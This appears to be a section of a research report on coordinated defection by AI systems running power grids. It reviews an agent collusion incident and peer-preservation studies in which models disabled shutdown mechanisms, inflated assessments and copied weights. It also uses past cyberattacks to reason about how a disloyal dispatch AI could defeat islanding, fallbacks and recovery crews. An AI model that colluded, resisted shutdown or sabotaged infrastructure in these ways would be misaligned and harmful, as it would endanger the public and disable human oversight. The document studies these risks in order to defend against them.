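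The 90% figure covers only agents that were already using the board, many of which were already trying to cheat. Most of the tens of thousands of agents never found the board. One researcher noted that OpenAI had trained its agents to collaborate in certain cases, which may explain some of their willingness to follow one another. The agents were trying to pass a test by means they knew were forbidden, and the investigation did not cover whether they would have done more serious harm.

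Wijk and colleagues had six days at OpenAI and about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words or word fragments long. They relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts, although it had taken part, and they couldn't question the main model at all. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published account, but the investigators say it removed nothing important to their conclusions beyond what they note. They took no payment but used about $400,000 of free computing credits. They also disclose that their wish not to discourage companies from inviting outside investigators affected some of their drafting decisions.

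The attack faded after many of the agents, including its main coordinators, stopped running at the same moment on July 12, probably because some outside process ended them. Operators could not shut down a group of dispatch units as easily, because they would need something else to run the grid.

The incident is strong evidence that copies of one model can form a group and act together against their instructions, without anyone planning it. It is much weaker evidence about whether models from different lineages would do the same. Copies of GPT-5.6 Sol joined the research model, but both models came from one developer, and the investigation does not establish how closely they were related.

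### Models that protect other models

*Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (Potter et al., 2026) tested the narrower question of whether a model would protect another model from being shut down, using eight models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and three Chinese companies.

In each scenario, a model worked for a fictional company and had to assess another AI agent or manage the server that stored that agent's weights. Doing the job properly would lead to the other agent's shutdown. Nobody asked the model to prevent this. It only learned, for example from a company file, how well it had worked with the other agent. The replication *Peer Preservation in LLMs* describes three versions of this history, with trust scores of 9.5, 5.2 and 2.1 out of 10.

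Potter and colleagues looked for four kinds of misconduct: giving the other agent a better assessment than it deserved, disabling the shutdown mechanism, behaving properly only when watched, and copying the agent's weights to another server. All eight models did some of these things, to some degree even for uncooperative agents, but more often for agents they had worked well with, at rates of up to 99%. Kahn (2026) reports in *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* that Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown mechanism for a friendly agent in 99.7% of trials. Claude Haiku 4.5 refused openly, called the shutdown unethical and argued that the other agent deserved an appeal.

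Axios' *When AI agents help each other instead of following orders* (2026) reports the objection that the peer-preservation results may reflect how the researchers built the scenarios, and that the models may have recognised the scenarios as tests. John Dickerson of Mozilla.ai expected models to protect each other, because they learn from human writing and people tend to be protective. Peter Wallich of the Constellation Institute thought it sounder to say that "models are just doing weird things". Yujin Potter replied that the term "peer-preservation" describes an outcome, not a motive.

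The researchers have partly answered the objection about artificial scenarios. Earlier work by Google DeepMind found that models schemed to save themselves mainly when their prompts stressed the importance of reaching a goal. According to Kahn, the new prompts contained no such language, and Gemini 3.1 Pro also frequently copied another model's weights when it ran in software that companies use for their agents. The scenario was still fictional, so a model could have recognised it as a test.

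*Peer Preservation in LLMs* repeated the main experiments on five of the models. The effect went in the same direction in most scenarios, but the rates for Gemini 3 Flash differed from the originals by more than 20 percentage points. When Potter's team reran that model, their results also differed from those they had published. The exact percentages are therefore unreliable, perhaps because Google had changed the model in the meantime.

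The replication also replaced the AI agent with a human employee who would be fired after a bad assessment. The four models in this test protected the human about as much as they had protected the AI. *The AI kill switch just got harder to find* (Rogelberg, 2026) quotes the original researchers as suggesting either a general reluctance to harm others or "something resembling AI solidarity". The comparison with human employees favours the first explanation and makes an alliance of AI systems against people look less likely, since the same reluctance would protect people too.

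A lenient supervising model can still help a defector, whatever the supervisor's motive, and it can give an undeserved good report without a plan or a partner. If it avoids reports that might get a dispatch unit shut down, the unit risks less by misbehaving and needs less confidence that others will join it before it acts.

### Drexler's case that collusion is fragile

Eric Drexler, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that people can prevent AI systems from colluding. He was writing about oracles, AI systems that answer questions and do not pursue goals of their own, but the argument has wider uses, and he reprinted it in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*. In Drexler's view, collusion becomes harder as the systems differ more in their abilities, knowledge, situations and roles, and as those roles become more adversarial. Auditors, competitors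 and red teams (which attack a system to find its faults) all have reason to expose a plot.

If each of 20 systems independently has a 5% chance of exposing a plot, the chance that none does is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. With 100 systems, it is 0.6%. But if all the systems are copies that decide alike, the chance that none exposes it stays at 95%, however many there are. The hypothetical region's dispatch units run the same model on the same data to do the same job, which is close to the opposite of what Drexler recommends.

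The attack on Hugging Face doesn't refute Drexler's claim, since the agents were mostly identical, sought the same information and had no auditors among them. The peer-preservation results are harder to reconcile with it, because the models were assigned to audit other agents and protected them. Telling a system to audit others may not be enough to make it adversarial. A fairer test of the claim would use competing systems that gain from exposing each other's faults.

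The usual reply is that sufficiently intelligent systems would see through any arrangement that sets them against each other. Each could predict how the others would behave and cooperate with those it expected to cooperate, so that they reached a result they all preferred. Human designers would have little hope of foreseeing how. Drexler has responded that the original argument never assumed limited intelligence. This seems right as far as it goes, because predicting another system takes information as well as intelligence. A clever unit can estimate q more accurately, but it may correctly conclude that the others won't join. The usual reply is stronger if the systems can study each other for years or, as copies can, learn about each other by examining themselves.

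Critics also doubt that developers can make AI systems diverse enough. Many kinds of mind may be possible, including some that would never conspire against people, but developers build today's leading models with similar methods and data. The 52% agreement between different models in the matching game suggests that they differ, but only modestly.

Others accept much of Drexler's argument but think it needs large groups and careful design. They expect collusion between only two systems facing each other, as in the debate method, to become almost certain as the systems become more capable. A grid company with one dispatch model and one supervising model would be in that position, even if the models came from different developers.

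## Islanding and required fallback modes

If AI systems in different regions might defect together, a natural precaution is to separate the regions. Grid engineers already know how to divide a network into islands that run alone, and governments require or recommend fallback modes for many essential services. The designers of these measures mostly had accidents and outside attackers in mind, but an AI dispatch unit that defects is an insider.

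### How a grid splits and restarts

The generators in a connected grid spin in step, which in Europe produces current at a frequency of 50 hertz (Hz), or cycles a second. If customers take more power than the generators supply, the generators slow down and the frequency falls.

Islanding begins when protective relays, automatic devices in substations, detect a disturbance such as falling frequency and open the circuit breakers, or large switches, on the lines to neighbouring areas. This works only if the sensors are accurate and the breakers open and stay open. It also assumes the trouble lies on the other side of the breakers.

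The new island then has to balance its own supply and demand. If it is short of power, its frequency at first falls each second by

f₀ × ΔP ÷ (2 × H × S)

Here f₀ is the normal frequency, ΔP is the shortfall and S is the combined capacity of the generators. H is how many seconds the energy in their spinning parts could replace their full output. Suppose an island has 10 gigawatts (GW) of generators with an H of four seconds, and is 1 GW short. Its frequency falls by 50 × 1 ÷ (2 × 4 × 10), or about 0.6 Hz, every second. After 1.6 seconds it reaches 49 Hz, where European grids start disconnecting customers automatically. If nothing stopped the fall, the frequency would reach 47.5 Hz after four seconds, and power stations might then disconnect to protect their equipment.

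Control-room staff working by telephone can't react that fast, so relays have to disconnect enough customers to stop the fall. A controller, human or automatic, then adjusts the power stations. Islanding relies on this controller working and trying to keep the power on.

If the island goes dark anyway, operators need a black start, a restart without outside power. Sobczak (2018), in *Grid planners put ‘black start’ technology to the test*, quotes an engineer who explains that any generator bigger than 30 or 40 megawatts needs a smaller one to power it. Operators therefore begin with a diesel, gas or hydroelectric plant that can start by itself. They use it to energise a line, called a cranking path, to a larger station, and reconnect customers a few at a time so supply and demand stay matched.

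Control-room and substation staff have to talk to each other throughout the restart. Janak, Chee and colleagues (2021), in *Talking After Lights Out*, point out that the communication networks need power, but the grid can't restart without communication. At the end, operators join the islands, which is safe only if the two sides have matching voltages and are in step. A working neighbouring grid makes all of this quicker because it can send power for the restart.

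### The Iberian restoration

Continental Spain and Portugal lost all power at 12:33 Spanish time on 28 April 2025. *28 April 2025 Blackout*, a summary from ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's grid operators, attributes this to several interacting causes, including generators that disconnected one after another and gaps in voltage control. The rest of Europe had no significant disturbance, apart from a brief one in a small area of southwest France.

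Hydroelectric plants and the lines to France and Morocco supplied some of the first power for the restart, according to ENTSO-E's *Grid incident in the power systems of Spain and Portugal* (2025). Most of the times listed in the table come from ENTSO-E (2025). The time for the Spanish islands comes from Power Peak Digest, and the last time in the table comes from Red Eléctrica (2025), which operates Spain's grid.

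| Spanish time | Time since the blackout | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 13:35 | 1 h 2 min | Eastern part of the France–Spain link carries power again |
| 15:30 | 2 h 57 min | Eight black-start islands are running in Spain |
| 16:11 | 3 h 38 min | First black-start plant starts in Portugal |
| 17:26 | 4 h 53 min | Second black-start plant starts in Portugal |
| 18:36 | 6 h 3 min | First line between Spain and Portugal carries power again |
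| 00:22 | 11 h 49 min | Portugal's transmission grid is complete |
| About 04:00 | 15 h 27 min | Spain's transmission grid is complete |
| 07:00 | 18 h 27 min | 99.95% of Spanish demand is back |

In Portugal, the gas plant at Tapada do Outeiro restored power to parts of Greater Porto. The Castelo de Bode plant, with help from Spain, supplied areas further south, as Industrial News' *Power being restored to Portugal and Spain as focus turns to cause* reports.

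Nobody was working against the crews, and two neighbouring countries could supply power. Even so, Portugal's black-start plants started only after failed attempts, and some lines tripped repeatedly. Digital Substation, summarising the investigators' final report, describes mandatory black-start tests every three years as critical. The restoration was quick for such a large blackout, but nearly all the conditions that islanding depends on were in place.

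### The same model in every island

Suppose the hypothetical country can split into ten islands, each run by a copy of the same dispatch model. Opening the breakers keeps an overload from spreading between islands, and cutting the data links keeps out a computer worm. But every copy would already have the intention to defect before anyone separated them, so separating them would do little good.

A defecting unit could also misuse islanding. If it controls the breakers, it can keep them closed while a neighbour's collapse blacks out the region too, or open them when the region is importing the most power. If the island in the example suddenly lost 2 GW of imports, its frequency would fall by 1.25 Hz a second and reach 49 Hz in 0.8 seconds. Relays that the dispatch unit doesn't control might still keep the power on in part of the region.

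Restarting the grid would also be harder. Spain could rely for power on France, whose operators wanted it to recover. In the hypothetical country, the same model runs every neighbouring island, and the copy running an island that still has power may be loyal or may be waiting for the others to reconnect. Operators who accepted power from that island would let its dispatch unit affect their own grid.

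Separation still makes a joint attack harder. A unit can't overload lines outside its own island, so it needs accomplices in the others to black out the whole country. If operators cut the data links as well as the power lines, the units can't agree on a time to attack or see whether the others have acted. But operators would have to find every shared service, including those not meant for messaging. The agents that attacked Hugging Face, for example, communicated through a package store.

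Suppose ten islands are each run by an AI system with an 80% chance of defecting. If the systems decide independently, all ten defect about 11% of the time (0.8¹⁰), and the other 89% of the time operators have at least one working island from which to restart the rest. If the systems all decide alike, operators have a working island only 20% of the time. Copies of one model that see different local conditions would probably fall somewhere between the two.

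The timing of the separation also matters. If operators split the grid at the start of a crisis, every unit notices at the same moment, and the split could serve as the signal to defect. Cutting the links between units years in advance would avoid this, but neighbouring regions would then need some other way to coordinate, such as staff who telephone each other.

### Restarting a grid under attack

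The Iberian crews could trust their instruments. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, studied what happens when crews can't, through a $77 million programme called RADICS (Rapid Attack Detection, Isolation and Characterization Systems). The programme was designed for a grid that a cyberattack had already blacked out. Its goal was to restore power within seven days, according to Daily Energy Insider's *Perspecta Labs assists DARPA with simulated cyberattack on Plum Island*.

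DARPA's *Technologies to Rapidly Restore the Electrical Grid after Cyberattack Come Online* (2021) describes seven exercises between 2017 and October 2020. The researchers built small substations on Plum Island, off the coast of New York, and joined them with live power lines isolated from the public grid. In each exercise, engineers had to build a cranking path and restore power to an important building while a red team attacked their systems.

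Sobczak watched part of the exercise in November 2018. In its scenario, large parts of the American grid had been dark for a month and backup batteries had run out. The participants ran two fictional utilities. Utility A had to bring power to Utility B, which had to keep the important building supplied whatever happened. Three inflatable tube figures above the building, powered by electric fans, showed whether it had electricity. They were partly a joke, but the red team could not fake what they showed by hacking the control system.

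Utility B assumed from the start that its computers were compromised and sent workers to operate the switches by hand. CyberScoop's *Mock grid, real threats* reports that the red team later wiped data, and the crews had to rebuild much of their network configuration. In Wired, Newman (2018) describes an attack that tripped the breakers in all seven low-voltage substations and forced the crews to start over from scratch.

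The crews built the cranking path, but on 6 November, the day before the exercise ended, they were still struggling to stabilise the two utilities' grids. Some of the 40 or 50 breakers were compromised, and researchers sometimes mistook normal activity for an attack.

Crews also found that a device they had just repaired could be reinfected almost as soon as they connected it to an unrepaired one. T&D World's *Situational Awareness for Black Start Recovery* (2020), by a scientist whose organisation built one of the tools, describes restoration as a series of small steps, with a check after each. Janak and colleagues used the same principle to design an emergency network that let crews connect devices only after inspecting them.

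The T&D World article also describes a simple defence, in which a technician visits a substation and sets a breaker to local control. Most breakers then ignore commands from the network. This should work as well against a dispatch unit as against a hacker. A region that used it would need enough technicians to reach its substations, and they would have to know which way to set each breaker.

By the last exercise, which lasted five days, there were three utilities, and volunteers from power companies and the National Guard ran the tools without relying on the researchers. DARPA thought that perhaps the most significant result was proof that the tools could catch threats.

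The exercises left some problems unsolved. Control Global's *Can the grid be restarted after a cyber attack* (2018) objected that the 2018 test ignored process sensors, the instruments that take the measurements. DARPA acknowledged that crews had no good way to find out what an infected device was doing. Without their usual software, engineers could spend weeks building the computer models they needed for a restart, though a prototype from Carnegie Mellon University reduced this to minutes on an ordinary laptop.

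RADICS is encouraging evidence that people can restart a small grid while someone tries to stop them. Crews on Plum Island searched for malware, removed it and put the cleaned device back into use. If the dispatch model itself is disloyal, crews know what to remove, but they then have to run the grid without it. The Plum Island volunteers came from companies where people still dispatched power themselves. After six years of AI dispatch, the hypothetical region might have few people left who can.

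### Cut off for three months

Government agencies now advise companies to prepare to run without outside networks for much longer than the Iberian blackout lasted. *CI Fortify* (2025), from Australia's cyber security agency, the Australian Signals Directorate, sets two goals for operators of essential services. They should be able to isolate their vital operational technology (the computers that control physical equipment) for three months while services continue, and to rebuild those systems completely. This isolation cuts data connections but not power lines.

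CISA (2026), the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, announced more detailed joint guidance in July. Australian Signals Directorate's *CI Fortify* (2026) explains how an operator should list its vital systems, find out how much service its most important customers need, and map every connection to the outside, including those to vendors and cloud services. A fictional electricity company then isolates itself in five stages:

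1. It blocks remote workers from the control systems.
2. It blocks remote access by staff on its own premises.
3. It cuts all links between office systems and control systems.
4. It cuts the less important links to other operators' control systems.
5. It isolates its control systems completely.

The company decides in advance what will trigger each stage and keeps a printed copy of the plan. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends testing the isolation of all vital systems, since testing only a few may miss something they depend on. Staff would have to do by hand any work that normally crosses the boundary. Long isolation also creates security risks, because software goes without updates and staff may bring in malware on the USB sticks they use to carry data.

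For a company with AI dispatch, the effect of isolation depends on where the model runs. If it runs in a vendor's data centre, isolation disconnects it, and the company has to dispatch without it for up to three months. If it runs on the company's own computers, isolation leaves it in control of the switches and cuts off outside specialists who might help remove it.

The agencies do not expect isolation to be enough in every case. According to SecurityWeek, CISA's version of the programme assumes that hostile actors already have a foothold in the control systems. The 2025 Australian guidance recommends offline backups so that systems can be rebuilt if an attack began before isolation or activates after it. Such a backup can replace a program that malware has altered, but it can't repair a model that has been disloyal since training, because the backup is a copy of the same model. The company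 would need to have kept the older software that the model replaced, or the people and procedures to work by hand.

The Australian Signals Directorate's *New advice to help organisations isolate their vital OT and enabling systems* mentions advanced AI, but as something that makes malicious actors more capable. The advice isn't compulsory. Crowell & Moring's *CISA’s “CI Fortify” Initiative Signals New Expectations for Critical Infrastructure Resilience*, a law firm's note to clients, says that CISA's programme is not binding regulation but will be hard to ignore after an incident.

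### What the fallback rules assume

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act legally requires high-risk AI systems to be "as resilient as possible regarding errors, faults or inconsistencies". Developers may achieve this through redundancy, including "backup or fail-safe plans", but they don't have to provide a fallback. A separate paragraph requires protection against "unauthorised third parties" who try to alter a system, for instance by poisoning its training data. A lawyer might argue that defection is a kind of fault, but the article doesn't explicitly require developers to plan for it.

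Article 15 may not cover a dispatch unit. In electricity supply, the Act treats an AI system as high-risk if it is a safety component, and an explanatory passage describes safety components as parts that protect infrastructure but aren't needed for it to function. A grid can't function without dispatch, so a dispatch unit may not qualify. Article 15 was originally due to apply to these high-risk systems from 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying this to as late as 2 December 2027.

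The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks and other financial firms since January 2025. If a technology supplier supports a critical function, the firm must have a plan for leaving that supplier without disrupting its own business. The plan must cover the supplier failing, the service getting worse and the contract ending. The firm must test the plan and identify another supplier or a way to do the work itself.

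DORA is stricter than Article 15 because it requires firms to have an alternative. But exit plans suit a departure that takes months, as the Pentagon's departure from Anthropic did, while AI systems that settle payments could defect within hours. DORA also requires firms to consider whether they depend too much on one supplier or several closely connected ones, but an unconnected supplier might still sell a model of the same lineage.

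The most specific advice about AI is voluntary. It comes from CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, which nine agencies from seven countries published in December 2025. The agencies want every process that uses AI to be able to revert to manual control or traditional automation. Operators should set thresholds for reverting, for instance when the AI system's outputs are no longer accurate or safe enough, and incident response plans should include ways to bypass or replace the system. The agencies also warn that staff may lose the skills they need to run equipment without AI.

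These thresholds would catch a model that gets worse as conditions change, which the agencies call drift. They would be much less likely to catch a dispatch unit that performs perfectly until it defects, because the blackout might already have begun by the time its outputs crossed a threshold.

The table compares who would notice a failure under each set of rules and who would order the switch to a fallback.

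| Rules | Failure they assume | Who notices | Who orders the switch | Could AI be involved? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 15 | Errors, faults and outside attackers | Not specified; Article 14 requires human oversight | Not specified; Article 14 requires that people can stop the system | Yes, in detecting faults and in an automatic fallback |
| DORA exit plans | A supplier that fails, gets worse or loses its contract | The financial firm | The firm's managers | Yes, if AI monitors the supplier or advises the managers |
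| December 2025 principles | Inaccurate outputs, drift and cyberattacks | Operators and monitoring software | An operator or an automatic threshold | Yes, in monitoring and in automatic thresholds |

None of the three prohibits using AI to detect the failure. In the hypothetical country, where supervisors mostly read summaries by other AI systems, a person might have sole authority to order manual control and still never learn that it was necessary. The December 2025 principles offer a partial remedy, which is to train staff to check AI outputs against other evidence, such as voltage readings, vibration sensors and their own senses. Similarly, a grid company could give the authority to order manual control to someone who sees readings that don't pass through the dispatch unit.

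## Cyberattacks that defeated safety systems and fallbacks

Attackers have shown operators false readings while damaging their machines, which is why readings from independent instruments matter. Other attackers have disabled safety equipment, switched off backup power or sabotaged the controls that staff needed for repairs. Most of these protections were adequate for accidents, but their record against deliberate attacks is mixed.

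### False readings at Natanz

Iran enriches uranium at Natanz in centrifuges, machines that spin uranium gas at high speed. The early models broke so often that engineers built a protection system to keep the plant running. If a centrifuge began to vibrate, valves isolated it, and staff could replace it while the others kept spinning. If so many valves closed that gas pressure built up, a relief valve let the excess out. In effect, the plant had redundancy and islanding on a small scale.

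The Stuxnet computer worm turned this system against the centrifuges. *To Kill a Centrifuge* (Langner, 2013) analyses two versions of the worm. The earlier one, which someone uploaded to a virus-scanning website in 2007, took over the protection system's controllers. It recorded 21 seconds of normal readings and replayed them to the operators' screens and software alarms throughout the attack. Meanwhile, it raised the pressure in the centrifuges and kept the relief valves shut.

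Langner found that Stuxnet replayed false readings only during its attack on the centrifuges' pressure, though popular accounts usually connect them with the attack on speed. The later version, from 2009, suspended the controllers' normal program while it sped the rotors up and slowed them down, so any screen that showed rotor speed would have kept its last normal value. Staff could probably have heard the rotors slow from 63,000 revolutions a minute almost to a standstill, but only if they had taken off their protective headsets.

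The extent of the damage Stuxnet did is uncertain. Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010), in *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant*, report that Iran replaced about 1,000 centrifuges in late 2009 or early 2010, a large number even for such unreliable machines. Stuxnet could explain this, but no public information shows how many controllers it infected.

The attackers seem to have limited the damage on purpose. The pressure attack could have destroyed hundreds of centrifuges at once, but Iranian engineers would then have found the cause fairly easily. A moderate rise in pressure would make rotors wear out early, and a few more broken centrifuges would not look strange in a plant where staff were used to breakages. Deliberate failures can therefore go unnoticed in a system that tolerates random ones.

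The pressure attack also depended on the exact layout of the plant. Iran later changed the number of centrifuges in each group, which would have made the attack useless.

### The Ukrainian blackouts

On 23 December 2015, attackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers of three Ukrainian distribution companies. It was the first publicly acknowledged blackout caused by a cyberattack. E-ISAC's *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016), which the North American electricity industry's centre for sharing security information produced with the training organisation SANS, divides the attack into three parts:

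- In the primary attack, the intruders took over the companies' control systems and opened circuit breakers in the substations.
- In the supporting attacks, they scheduled backup power supplies to switch off and flooded a call centre with thousands of telephone calls.
- In the amplifying attacks, they wiped computers and disabled the devices that carried commands to the substations, so that operators couldn't close the breakers remotely even if they got their computers working again.

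According to E-ISAC, the intruders cut the power by giving ordinary commands through the companies' own control systems. Malicious software gave them access and slowed the recovery, but it did not directly cause the blackout. Idaho National Laboratory's *Precursor Analysis Report* (2022) describes operators at one company watching their cursors move across the screen and open the breakers.

The three companies used control software from different vendors, so the intruders had more to learn, but they still attacked all three within half an hour.

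The companies' last fallback, manual operation, still worked. Crews went to the substations, operated the equipment by hand, and restored power within six hours. E-ISAC rated the overall effect on Ukraine's power system as low because the blackout was short and affected a small share of customers. But according to Idaho National Laboratory, the companies were still running the substations by hand more than two months later.

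A second attack, on 17 December 2016, blacked out part of the Kyiv region by disabling one transmission substation. It initially looked less serious than the first, and switching to manual operation helped restore power in just over an hour. But the malware also contained a tool for disabling the relays that protect equipment from excess current.

Joe Slowik, a researcher at the industrial security company Dragos, later concluded that the blackout was only the first step, according to SecurityWeek's *Russian Hackers Behind Ukraine Power Outage May Have Sought More Damage*. He thinks the attackers wanted operators to restore power while the relays were out of action. By following their normal recovery procedure, the operators could then have caused a surge and damaged equipment that takes a long time to replace, and the blackout might have lasted for months.

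This is an inference from the malware's design and the order of its actions. The plan, if it was one, failed because the tool contained programming errors. The attackers also reached far fewer control systems than the hundreds they tried to disrupt. Even with the relays disabled, other protective equipment might have prevented the damage.

Dragos' *CRASHOVERRIDE*, an earlier analysis of the same malware, estimated that even a simultaneous attack on several sites would cause outages of hours or perhaps a few days. The later estimate of months applies only if the attack physically damages equipment, so how long an outage lasts depends largely on whether some protection survives that the attacker can't reach.

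### A refinery's safety controllers

Refineries have separate safety systems that shut a process down when it becomes dangerous. In 2017, intruders at Petro Rabigh, a large refinery and chemical plant on Saudi Arabia's Red Sea coast, installed malware on the safety systems' controllers. The malware, later known as Triton, could replace the controllers' code. E&E News reports that an investigator told a conference the worst outcome could have been an explosion or a release of toxic gas.

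The refinery had an early warning in June, when the malware accidentally tripped one safety controller and stopped the plant. Specialists from the manufacturer blamed a mechanical fault, and the refinery restarted after a week. According to Idaho National Laboratory's *Case Study* (2022), this mistake gave the intruders another two months inside the network.

On 4 August, the safety system shut the refinery down again. Engineers saw nothing unusual on their screens or on the plant floor. Investigators later found that the controllers had detected a mismatch between the code in their redundant processors. The refinery lost ten days of production, but no equipment was damaged. People who knew of the investigation told E&E News that the intruders had probably not meant to trigger the shutdown and were waiting for a better moment.

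Redundancy helped here because the processors were supposed to be identical and the malware had made them differ. The same check would not expose three copies of a dispatch model that had been disloyal since training, because their code would match. Like the railway signals in Gothenburg, the refinery could also stop safely if something seemed wrong.

A simpler protection, a switch operated by a physical key, limited how far the malware could spread. The intruders could overwrite only the controllers that staff had left in "program" mode. After the attack, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security advised companies to remove the key, store it securely and set up an alarm for when a controller is in this mode.

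Once the intruders realised that investigators had found them, they fought to keep their access. The refinery's security team changed passwords and added a second login step, but the intruders had already prepared a way to intercept its codes. The first team of specialists could not remove the intruders, so the company eventually had to bring in an outside security firm.

### Poland, December 2025

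The most recent major attack hit Poland on 29 December 2025, during cold, snowy weather. The *Energy Sector Incident Report* by CERT Polska, the country's computer emergency response team, describes attacks on at least 30 wind and solar farms, a manufacturing company and a plant that supplies heat to nearly half a million customers. The attackers aimed to cause destruction and demanded no money. The Record's *Poland uncovers second heat plant cyberattack that went hidden for months* reports that the attacks were formally attributed to Russia's Federal Security Service in July 2026.

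At the wind and solar farms, the attackers damaged the equipment that grid operators use to monitor and control each site. The farms kept generating power, but the operators could no longer communicate with them. In two cases, the attackers also disabled protective relays. They locked staff out of other devices, apparently to slow repairs, and erased many of the records that investigators would need.

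The large heat plant was better protected. Intruders had been in its network for months and obtained administrator accounts that let them move through it freely. When they launched a program to destroy data, the antivirus software did not detect it. A separate detection system had planted decoy files and raised an alarm when the program began to alter them. This system stopped the destruction on more than 100 computers, and a second attempt the same day also failed.

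In August 2026, CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* revealed an attack on another heat plant, which supplies about 50,000 people. The intruders got in through a wind farm on the same private mobile network. They stopped the controllers of a steam turbine and a water treatment system, then set passwords so that staff couldn't restart them.

Staff began resetting the controllers and loading backup copies of their programs at about 7:30 in the morning, while the intruders were still in the network. Customers never lost heating. Maintenance was under way, so the plant first assumed a contractor had made a mistake. CERT Polska investigated further only because it knew about the other attacks that day.

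A senior Polish minister said that the attacks announced in January had come "very close" to causing a blackout for almost 500,000 people, but CERT Polska found that the grid would have remained stable even if all 30 wind and solar farms had stopped generating. CERT Polska's finding doesn't cover the large heat plant, so they could both be right, but it is good evidence that losing the farms alone would not have brought down the grid.

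### Attacking the protection with the main system

If a dangerous condition arises in a plant once every ten years, and the safety system independently fails one time in 1,000 when needed, an accident happens about once every 10,000 years. That figure doesn't apply when an attacker disables the safety system and then creates the dangerous condition.

The table shows how each group of attackers dealt with protection and recovery as well as with the equipment that did the main work.

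| Attack | Main target | Alarms and protection | Backup and recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stuxnet, earlier version | Centrifuges | Replayed normal readings and took over the protection system | No known attack |
| Ukraine, 2015 | Circuit breakers | Locked operators out of their computers | Switched off backup power, blocked telephone lines and cut remote control |
| Ukraine, 2016 | Circuit breakers | Tried to disable protective relays | Deleted files needed for recovery |
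| Triton, 2017 | Unknown | Reprogrammed safety controllers | Resisted efforts to remove them |
| Poland, 2025 | Heat plants and links to wind and solar farms | Disabled some protective relays | Locked devices and tried to destroy data |

Attacks on recovery are attractive because they can multiply the harm without a larger first strike. A blackout that lasts two months instead of six hours leaves customers without power for about 240 times as long. A power company that checks its circuit breakers, backup batteries and telephone lines separately might find each one reliable and still be unprepared to lose them all in the same half hour.

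Several of the attacks were also mistaken for ordinary faults. Broken centrifuges were normal at Natanz, the manufacturer's specialists found a mechanical explanation at Petro Rabigh, and the Polish plant blamed a contractor. These were reasonable guesses, because most unexplained faults are accidents. But an adversary can exploit the tendency to assume an accident and keep working after the first sign of trouble. Where AI systems write the fault reports, as in the hypothetical country, a disloyal one could also supply the innocent explanation.

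### Access, preparation and mistakes

Even so, the attacks on Ukraine and Poland caused only short disruptions, and Triton did no physical damage. The attackers were outsiders who had to overcome obstacles at every stage. AI systems that already run the equipment would not face some of those obstacles.

Gaining access took the attackers a long time. In Ukraine, they entered the companies' networks more than six months before the 2015 blackout, and perhaps as early as May 2014. Idaho National Laboratory later identified 34 signs that staff had a relatively good chance of noticing in that period. Trend Micro's *New Critical Infrastructure Facility Hit by Group Behind TRITON* reports that, at another facility, the group behind Triton spent almost a year in the network before it reached the computer that programs the safety system. At the large Polish heat plant, the first suspicious activity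 came nine months before the attack.

A dispatch unit skips this stage because it already has permission to operate the switches, so a security team has no break-in to discover. It would have to break in only to reach equipment outside its job, such as a safety controller on a separate network. This is a strong reason to keep such equipment out of its reach, even if connecting it would be convenient.

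The attackers also had to prepare for each target separately, which limited the size of the attacks. The intruders in Ukraine had to learn three control systems to black out three companies. In the hypothetical country, copies of one model already control every region, so they could attack them all without any of this preparation.

Ignorance and programming errors also hindered human attackers. The relay tool failed in Ukraine, an error exposed the malware at Petro Rabigh, and the intruders in the second Polish heat plant could not connect to some of its motor controls, most likely because they had not studied them well enough. An AI system that had run a plant for six years would probably make fewer such mistakes. It would know which equipment was old, which backups staff had never tested, and where crews would go first under the recovery plan.

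A dispatch unit would still have to do some things for the first time. It gets daily practice at switching power lines but none at disabling protective relays, and it can't try that on the real grid without risking discovery. This lack of practice matters most when an attack has many steps. If ten steps must all work and each independently has a 90% chance of success, the attack succeeds only 35% of the time. If experience raises the chance for each step to 99%, the attack succeeds 90% of the time. E-ISAC was confident that the attackers in Ukraine had tested their methods beforehand, probably on their own equipment. An AI system could do something similar in a detailed simulation of the grid, but only for equipment that the simulation represents accurately.

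The attackers at Natanz avoided mass destruction to stay hidden, which limited the harm to their victims. AI systems waiting to defect together have the same reason to avoid attention, but they lose that reason for restraint once they act openly.

### Independent checks, keys and crews

The detection system at the Polish heat plant is encouraging because it worked against intruders who already had administrator accounts. It relied on decoy files that nobody has a legitimate reason to alter, so it didn't have to identify the intruders. A similar check could catch an AI system that tried to wipe computers, provided the AI couldn't switch off the check and didn't know which files were decoys.

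Harmful dispatch orders are harder to catch because shutting down a power station or opening a breaker is a normal part of the job, and each order in a series might look reasonable even when the combination is disastrous. An independent check would need to work out the orders' combined effect, using measurements that the dispatch unit can't alter.

The key on the safety controllers that Triton targeted would limit an AI system about as well as it limited the intruders, since neither can turn a physical key remotely. But at Petro Rabigh, somebody had left controllers in the wrong mode. An AI system that schedules maintenance could cause the same lapse by asking a technician to leave the key in that position until the next visit. Companies would need a rule about the key that technicians follow even when the schedule contradicts it, and an alarm that does not pass through the AI system.

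Backup copies would also still help with some equipment. The Polish staff restored controllers whose original programs were sound. If a dispatch unit locked or altered ordinary controllers, staff could restore them too, as long as they kept the copies where the unit could not change them. They would then have to keep the unit from reconnecting, or it could undo their repairs.

Manual operation was probably the most important limit on the attacks in Ukraine, and a dispatch unit can't prevent a technician from closing a breaker set to local control. But it can make the job harder. Because it has the recovery plan, it could send crews to the wrong substations, report that a dangerous line is safe or cut off the control room's telephones. The suspected plan behind the 2016 attack shows that crews might also restore power to equipment whose protection no longer works. They would have to check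 the relays first, which is slower but makes their procedure much harder to exploit.

How fast a company can restore power by hand depends on how many trained people it still employs. If AI control had led the Ukrainian companies to keep only a tenth of their field crews, the six hours of manual work might have taken 60. The crews could also reconnect to a working transmission grid, because the attackers had struck only the local distribution networks. If AI systems brought down the transmission grid as well, closing the breakers in a substation would not restore power until someone restarted the grid.

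## Two-person rules when both parties are the same model

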